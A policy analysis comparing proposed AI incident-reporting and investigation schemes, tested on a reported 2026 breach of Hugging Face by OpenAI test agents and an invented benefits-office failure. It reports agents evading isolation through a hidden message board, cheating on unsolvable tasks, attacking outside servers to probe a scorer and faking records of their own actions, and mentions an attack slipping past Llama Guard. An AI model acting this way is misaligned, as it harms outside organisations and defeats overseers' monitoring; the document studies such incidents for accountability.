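In the third phase of Ortega's scheme, the receiving agency would do its own investigation. In the grid example, its investigators start work 20 days after the first call, once the danger has passed. The developer gives them everything the attacker sent to the model and everything the model produced, including its tool use and written reasoning. They find that the attacker used a new trick to get past Llama Guard, a small language model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. They then run many variations of the attack to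 find out which words got it through. They also want to know whether the developer failed to foresee this kind of attack or foresaw it and failed to stop it, since the two need different remedies.

Ortega cites the Federal Select Agent Program as the precedent for this access in biology. Its inspectors can enter a laboratory without warning if it works with certain dangerous organisms, and can read its records. In nuclear power, investigators interview key staff and read the plant's operating logs.

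Software is easier to investigate than an aircraft in one way, because an investigator with the right version of a model can repeat its failure hundreds of times. These repetitions show which inputs cause the failure, but not necessarily why. Ortega noted in 2025 that no method could reliably explain a particular output. If an agent's failure depended on a web page that has since changed, investigators can't recreate it at all.

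Wei and Heim judge that AI incident investigation is still immature. Ortega leaves open whether a government agency would have the technical skill to do it. This gap is serious because an agency without its own experts would have to rely on the developer's account of what went wrong.

### Automatic recorders

NTSB investigators rely on flight recorders and similar devices in cars and ships. Dixon and Frase suggest exploring an equivalent for AI that would automatically save information about the system's surroundings when an incident happened, or take a "snapshot" of the model's technical data. They also want developers to be required to build systems that support investigations. A recorder would supplement incident reports with more detail.

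Dixon and Frase expect companies to resist if a recorder puts proprietary data or security at risk. Companies would have good reason to worry, because a full snapshot could include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and anyone who stole them could run a copy of the model. A recorder on an AI office assistant would also save its users' emails and documents.

But an investigator doesn't need a new copy of the weights for every incident, because most systems' weights stay the same until the developer releases an update. The developer could archive each version once, then record which version was running, what instructions it received and what its tools returned. It could keep all of this on its own servers until an investigator asked for it. Keeping the records there would protect trade secrets better than sending snapshots to the government, but it works only if the developer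 can't alter them or delete them too soon. The American kill switch bill would similarly require companies to preserve weights and telemetry, the data recorded automatically as a system runs.

### Advice, orders and repair plans

The designs differ on who decides what to change once investigators know the cause. CSET's board would give advice. In transport, this works partly because the FAA can turn the NTSB's advice into rules for airlines, and the road safety agency NHTSA can do the same for cars. No US agency has a comparable role for general-purpose AI, so developers could ignore the board unless Congress also gave a regulator power to act on its findings.

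Ortega's agency could issue orders. After the attack on the grid, it makes two. This developer, and any other that doesn't test how well its models can prepare targeted phishing, must add the threat to its national security case. Developers must also test new systems, before release, against a set of tasks that the agency has built from the attack on Llama Guard. Ortega offers these precedents for the power to issue such orders:

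| Event | What the regulator changed afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, 1975 | A research programme, then new fire safety rules in 1980 |
| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Resident inspectors at every plant, and explicit estimates of the probability of accidents |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Reinforced cockpit doors |
| Crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 | A rise in co-pilots' minimum flying time from 190 to 1,500 hours |

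These cases show that regulators have such powers and use them. Ortega gives no figures on whether the new rules prevented accidents, and some of the differences between these industries and AI are reasons for caution. The fire rules took five years, and an AI developer would have replaced the model involved several times in that period. Developers' safeguards may also have little in common with one another, whereas a reinforced door works much the same way in every airliner. Attackers will look for a way round any fix, and developers could train their safeguards to recognise the agency's test tasks without making them much better at stopping new attacks.

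An AI developer can change a safeguard for every user of its hosted service in a day, whereas airlines had to refit their aircraft. Orders would therefore suit AI best if they required a result, such as stopping a class of attack, and let the developer choose the method. The agency could then keep updating its tests and withhold some of them from developers.

GovAI's recommendation comes close to this. Developers would have to write plans to fix their failures, and someone would check that they carried them out. The engineers who know the system would choose the repair, but they couldn't close the case by promising to do better. For the attack on the grid, the checker could run the original attack and several new variations against the repaired model. If any still worked, the developer would have to revise its plan. The main risk is that a developer writes a plan that is easy to carry out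 but doesn't address the cause, so the checker should also be able to reject such a plan.

### Sharing the lessons

A repair at one company doesn't help a competitor with the same weakness. GovAI notes that the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry, and recommends that reporting laws ensure they are shared. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society told Bloomberg Government that companies could investigate a root cause if they saw several incidents together. If an agent deleted a backup, its developer might blame bad luck, but would investigate further if it knew of five more such deletions.

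Some developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already have an agreement to share information privately about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to frontier models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute, which describes the agreement, found that details of its use were unclear. The agreement deals only with national security and public safety, so members would have no reason to use it to share a fault that made their models discriminate against job applicants. Companies that build products on these models may never hear about any of these problems.

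Dam incident reporting is more open. Wei and Heim describe a directory of dam safety incidents that engineers can use, which draws on several federal programmes, professional organisations and private collections. The programme that runs the directory also keeps a real-time database of new incidents, with guidelines written by state, federal and industry engineers. An AI agency could similarly publish a short account of each closed case, covering what failed, what stopped the harm and how to test for the same fault.

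The agency has to delay publishing a report that would help attackers, but it can't delay indefinitely. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, told Bloomberg Government that when organisations hide a breach, only the hackers know about it. The agency could warn other developers privately first, then publish once they have had time to fix the fault.

### How many analysts the work needs

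None of the main designs estimates how many staff this work would take. As an illustration, suppose the agency handled about 140 cases a month, the rate at which CLTR's Observatory found incidents (698 over five months). Suppose also that an analyst spent two days on each case, reading the report, calling the company, checking for similar cases and writing up the result. At 20 working days a month, the agency would need about 14 full-time analysts.

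Near misses could add many more reports. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm. If all 140 monthly cases involved harm and the proportion were the same for AI, the agency would also receive about 640 near-miss reports a month. At the highest estimate, 300 near misses for each harmful event, there would be 42,000.

| Cases each month | Time per near miss | Analyst-days each month | Analysts |
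|---|---|---|---|
| 140 incidents | None | 280 | 14 |
| 319 incidents, as in the Observatory's last month | None | 638 | 32 |
| 140 incidents and 640 near misses | A quarter of a day | 440 | 22 |
| 140 incidents and 640 near misses | Two days | 1,560 | 78 |
| 140 incidents and 42,000 near misses | A quarter of a day | 10,780 | 539 |

The result depends mostly on how closely analysts read near misses. With 640 a month, the agency could look briefly at each and investigate only those that form a pattern. With 42,000 a month, it would have to use software to sort and group them, and analysts would read a sample.

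The starting figure could easily be wrong, because the 698 incidents came from public posts on one social network rather than from reports to a government. Some of them caused no harm, which would lower the estimate of near misses. Growth in the number of cases could also create a backlog. If the agency hired 14 analysts for the average month and then received 319 cases in a month, it would finish 140 and leave 179 waiting.

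Major investigations would need separate staff, because an agency that staffed them from its 14 analysts would have less time to read new reports after a serious incident. A team of five working for three months would use 300 analyst-days, more than all 14 analysts have in a month.

In the FAS memo, Croxton and colleagues estimated a budget of $10 million to $25 million for the whole hub, which would probably cover the smaller teams. If each analyst cost $200,000 a year, including overheads, 14 would cost $2.8 million, 78 would cost $15.6 million, and 539 would cost about $108 million.

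### A database that nobody analyses

This stage can fail most easily if reports go into a database and nobody analyzes them. A legislature can create a database with one law, but it has to fund analysts every year, and nobody outside the agency will notice at first if the analysts are missing. Some proposals increase this risk by focusing on collection. The Center for Data Innovation asked Congress for two national databases, one for incidents and one for vulnerabilities, in *Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities* (2024). The House Science Committee Republicans' summary of H.R. 9333 describes reporting, collecting and tracking flaws but does not mention investigating them.

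A database can also contain too little data to analyse, as happened in US healthcare. When Dixon and Frase wrote, the federal government's voluntary patient safety programme had 103 registered providers, in a country with 6,129 hospitals. That was too few for even a large team of analysts to work out national trends. New York, by contrast, required reports, and its staff used them to write new rules for surgery.

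The number of reports is a poor guide to whether the system is working, because it can rise every year while nobody reads them. Better signs come from what happens to each report:

- Reports wait longer each month before a person reads them.
- Companies and victims file reports and never get a question back.
- The agency publishes totals but no warnings, and can't name a safeguard that a developer changed because of a report.
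- Staff can't quickly say how many incidents involved a particular model.

Auditors could test for this by picking 20 reports at random from the previous year and asking the agency what it did about each. For many, "nothing, because it was minor" would be a good answer if an analyst had written that down at the time. If nobody can tell whether anyone read a report, the agency needs more analysts or a higher reporting threshold.

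## Two incidents run through the designs

The designs are easier to compare when applied to the same incidents, and this section uses two that have little in common. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which was new and alarming but injured nobody. In the second incident, which is invented, an ordinary AI system at a benefits office wrongly stops payments to 4,000 people, leaving them without money for three weeks.

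### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

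Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were produced, so the attack did not improve their results.

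The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They also took control of a research cluster at OpenAI, though OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

Any reporting deadline would depend on when OpenAI knew about the problem:

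- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using a message board. On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- **5 July:** After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. Its repairs happened to wipe the message board, and testing resumed.
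- **8 July:** Agents set up a new board.
- **11 July:** Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, KQED reported.
- **19 and 20 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its agents to the attack.
- **21 July:** OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement.

### How the law treated the breach

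At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports required by SB 53, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later said the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Only one of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident could have applied, because the other three require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. In July, Arnold and Llerena tested the breach against each part of this remaining definition:

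1. The model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. They thought this was arguable, but nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
2. The deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it. This was arguably true, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
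3. The incident demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This was the hardest part to satisfy, because the breach caused little financial damage and no injuries.

Evidence on deception came out on 26 August, two weeks after the hearing. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained faked entries, all of them small tests. This makes deception easier to argue, but whenever the investigators saw agents give a reason for tampering, the reason was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. Whether the incident counts as deception may therefore depend on whether a scorer is part of a developer's "monitoring". Arnold and Llerena object to this kind of reporting criterion because a company must know a great deal about an incident to tell whether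 to report it, and reports are supposed to produce that knowledge.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office, which gained the power on 2 August to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) recounts that both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The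 EU's technology chief said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

The inquiry has not settled whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it did, but that the Act may not cover future incidents. Constantin reports that other lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still considered the question open.

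OpenAI's other incidents show how uncertain the duty to report is. OpenAI filed an EU report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

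On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, so it does not depend on whether SB 53 required a report. Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

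The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, which bears directly on voluntary reporting. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September.

### What METR's investigation could establish

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July, eight days after it disclosed its role, and the investigators published their findings four weeks later. A government agency might have struggled to move that fast. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

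This was enough to establish which models took part, how the agents cooperated, why they attacked Hugging Face and how they tried to falsify records. The investigators could also trace much of the trouble to the impossible tasks, which led agents to look for ways to cheat.

The investigation could not establish whether OpenAI had acted responsibly. Its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI also set the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July, so the investigators did not examine the message boards that agents had used during training since May, or the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when was still an open question.

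The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. These are the questions other developers would most need answered. METR has said a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

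The evidence was also limited because Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model themselves or take data directly from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

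An investigator with legal powers could have chosen its own dates and questions. It would still have needed AI to read the transcripts, but could have used a different company's model.

### An invented failure at a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to read payslips and flag people who earn too much to qualify. After an update, the system starts to treat one-off back payments as regular monthly income. Caseworkers are supposed to check each flag, but they approve them in batches. The office stops benefits for 4,000 people. Complaints build up on its phone line, and after three weeks a supervisor notices the pattern and restores the benefits.

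If each person was due £100 a week, the office has withheld £1.2 million. It can repay the money, but it can't undo a missed rent payment or a week without enough food.

At first, nobody involved knows everything that happened. The claimants know that their money has stopped, but not that software was responsible. The office knows how many people it has cut off. The supplier knows what changed in the update, but may not hear about the stopped payments. The office could record the episode as a mistake by its caseworkers, who approved every decision, and then no AI incident would appear in its records.

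This is the kind of failure that Shaffer Shane puts first for CLTR.

### Both cases under each design

The table applies each design as written, in the country it was intended for. For CLTR, it uses the 2024 paper and assumes that a central government department runs the benefits office.

| Design | Case | Must anyone report it? | By whom | To whom | How soon | What becomes public | Who investigates |
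|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase, CSET | Breach | Probably, but the harm threshold is not specified | Not specified | An independent external body | Promptly, with no set deadline | Lessons from an investigation | An independent agency, if "significant" |
| | Benefits | Probably, but the harm threshold is not specified | Not specified; claimants may also report | An independent external body | Promptly, with no set deadline | Lessons from an investigation | An independent agency, if "significant" |
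| Croxton and colleagues, FAS; Robusto, ARI | Breach | No | OpenAI, Hugging Face or others may | A hub at NIST | Not specified | Some of the data | Not specified |
| | Benefits | No | Claimants, the supplier or others may | A hub at NIST | Not specified | Some of the data | Not specified |
| Ortega, Apollo Research | Breach | Not for the unreleased model; possibly for GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | "A government agency" | 24 hours from discovery | Not specified | The same agency |
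| | Benefits | No | Nobody | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Nobody |
| Shaffer Shane, CLTR | Breach | No | Not specified | DSIT | Not specified | Not specified | DSIT |
| | Benefits | Yes | The department responsible | A government body | Not specified | Possibly the report | DSIT |
| Kara, GovAI | Breach | Yes | OpenAI | The authorities named in existing laws | The deadlines in existing laws | Lessons, shared across the industry | An independent investigator, if "sufficiently serious" |
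| | Benefits | No | Nobody | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Nobody |

CSET's design is the only one that could make reporting compulsory in both cases. It bases the duty to report on the harm rather than the kind of company involved, and both cases fit the OECD's definition of an incident. But Dixon and Frase left open how much harm triggers the duty and who has to report, so in the benefits case the office, the supplier or both might have to.

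The FAS and ARI hub would accept reports of both incidents but require neither. Its main incentive, better access to other contributors' reports, would appeal more to a developer than to a benefits office with no models of its own. An office that had just cut off benefits to 4,000 people would have little to gain from reporting, so the hub would probably learn of the failure from a claimants' group, if at all. Hugging Face could have reported the breach to the hub on 16 July, before OpenAI had made the connection.

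The design in GovAI's brief would catch the breach but miss the benefits failure, because the brief is meant to improve laws about frontier developers. Even if the office's software ran on a frontier model, the model's developer would see the payslips entered and the model's answers, but not the stopped payments.

CLTR's first steps have the opposite result. Shaffer Shane wants DSIT to hear about events like this breach, but OpenAI would have had no duty to report it, so DSIT would have learned of it from the news. Under the reporting duty in CLTR's 2025 proposals, the result would depend on what counts as "serious", as it does in the EU.

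Current U.S. federal practice also treats the two incidents differently. The breach meets the October definition of a control incident, so OpenAI could now report it through the voluntary federal channel. The benefits software's failure does not meet that definition because the software did nothing outside its assigned task.

### Results that depend on an undefined term

Under the scheme Ortega proposes for Apollo Research, OpenAI would not have to file a report on the research model, because it had not released that model. GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to classify. Suppose OpenAI's national security case for the public version had claimed that the model would not attack outside companies on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol agents helped carry out such an attack, but they ran without the public version's safeguards. OpenAI could argue that the claim still held for the public version, because its tests after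 the breach found that a model could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

Ortega does not say how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim, so OpenAI and the agency could disagree in good faith. A broader claim, such as one about the model's tendencies under any conditions, would make the breach clearly reportable.

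The definition of "discovery" matters as much, because it determines when the deadline starts. The table compares Ortega's 24-hour deadline with California's usual 15 days, on the assumption that the law covered the agents' behaviour from the beginning.

| What counts as discovery | Report due within 24 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| The alert on 27 June | 28 June | 12 July |
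| The security incident opened on 5 July | 6 July | 20 July |
| The link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 21 July | 4 August |

If the 27 June alert counted as discovery, Ortega's deadline would have required a report 13 days before the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and California's would have required one the day after they ran them. If discovery meant finding the link to Hugging Face, both reports would have come too late to prevent anything.

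Even the earliest date might not have helped, because not everyone who saw the warning signs understood them. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. A law could deal with this by starting the deadline when any employee has the relevant facts, but developers would then report many alerts that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when its staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test.

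The benefits case has the same problem. It is unclear whether the office discovers the failure when the first claimant calls, when the phone line fills up or when the supervisor sees the pattern in the third week.

GovAI recommends reporting near misses, but that alone might not have covered the warning signs in May and June. If California only added near misses to SB 53, developers would have to report events that almost caused death, injury or catastrophe. Agents leaving each other messages would not obviously qualify, and the breach itself might not either, since it did not come close to killing anyone. To get the result Kara wants, lawmakers would also have to add unauthorised access by an AI agent to the list of incidents. An agent that reached the internet without permission but had not yet entered anyone's systems would then be a near miss.

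In CSET's design, the independent agency investigates an incident if it is "significant", but it is unclear what counts as significant. If the agency borrowed the US government's test for cyber incidents, a lawyer could argue that 4,000 wrongly stopped payments meet it, or that a £1.2 million error that the office corrected in three weeks does not.

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on how much an event is likely to change what the government or the public knows about risk. Unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in dangerous fields and failures of safety or security could all qualify. This test would easily cover the breach, without anyone having to prove deception first. It suits the benefits case less well. Arnold and Llerena expect some kinds of event to become less important to report once people understand them, and a government may already understand quite well how software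 can misread a payslip, though that understanding would not help the 4,000 claimants.

Simple factual triggers would avoid much of this argument. For example, a law could require a report whenever an AI agent enters an outside organisation's computers without permission, or whenever an AI system's error cuts off essential income for more than 1,000 people. OpenAI would have known by 20 July that it had to report, and the benefits office would have known as soon as it counted the stopped payments. The thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, and an office that wrongly cut off 900 people would not have to report it. Fixed triggers would also miss new kinds of failure, so they would work best alongside a channel where anyone can report events the triggers don't cover.
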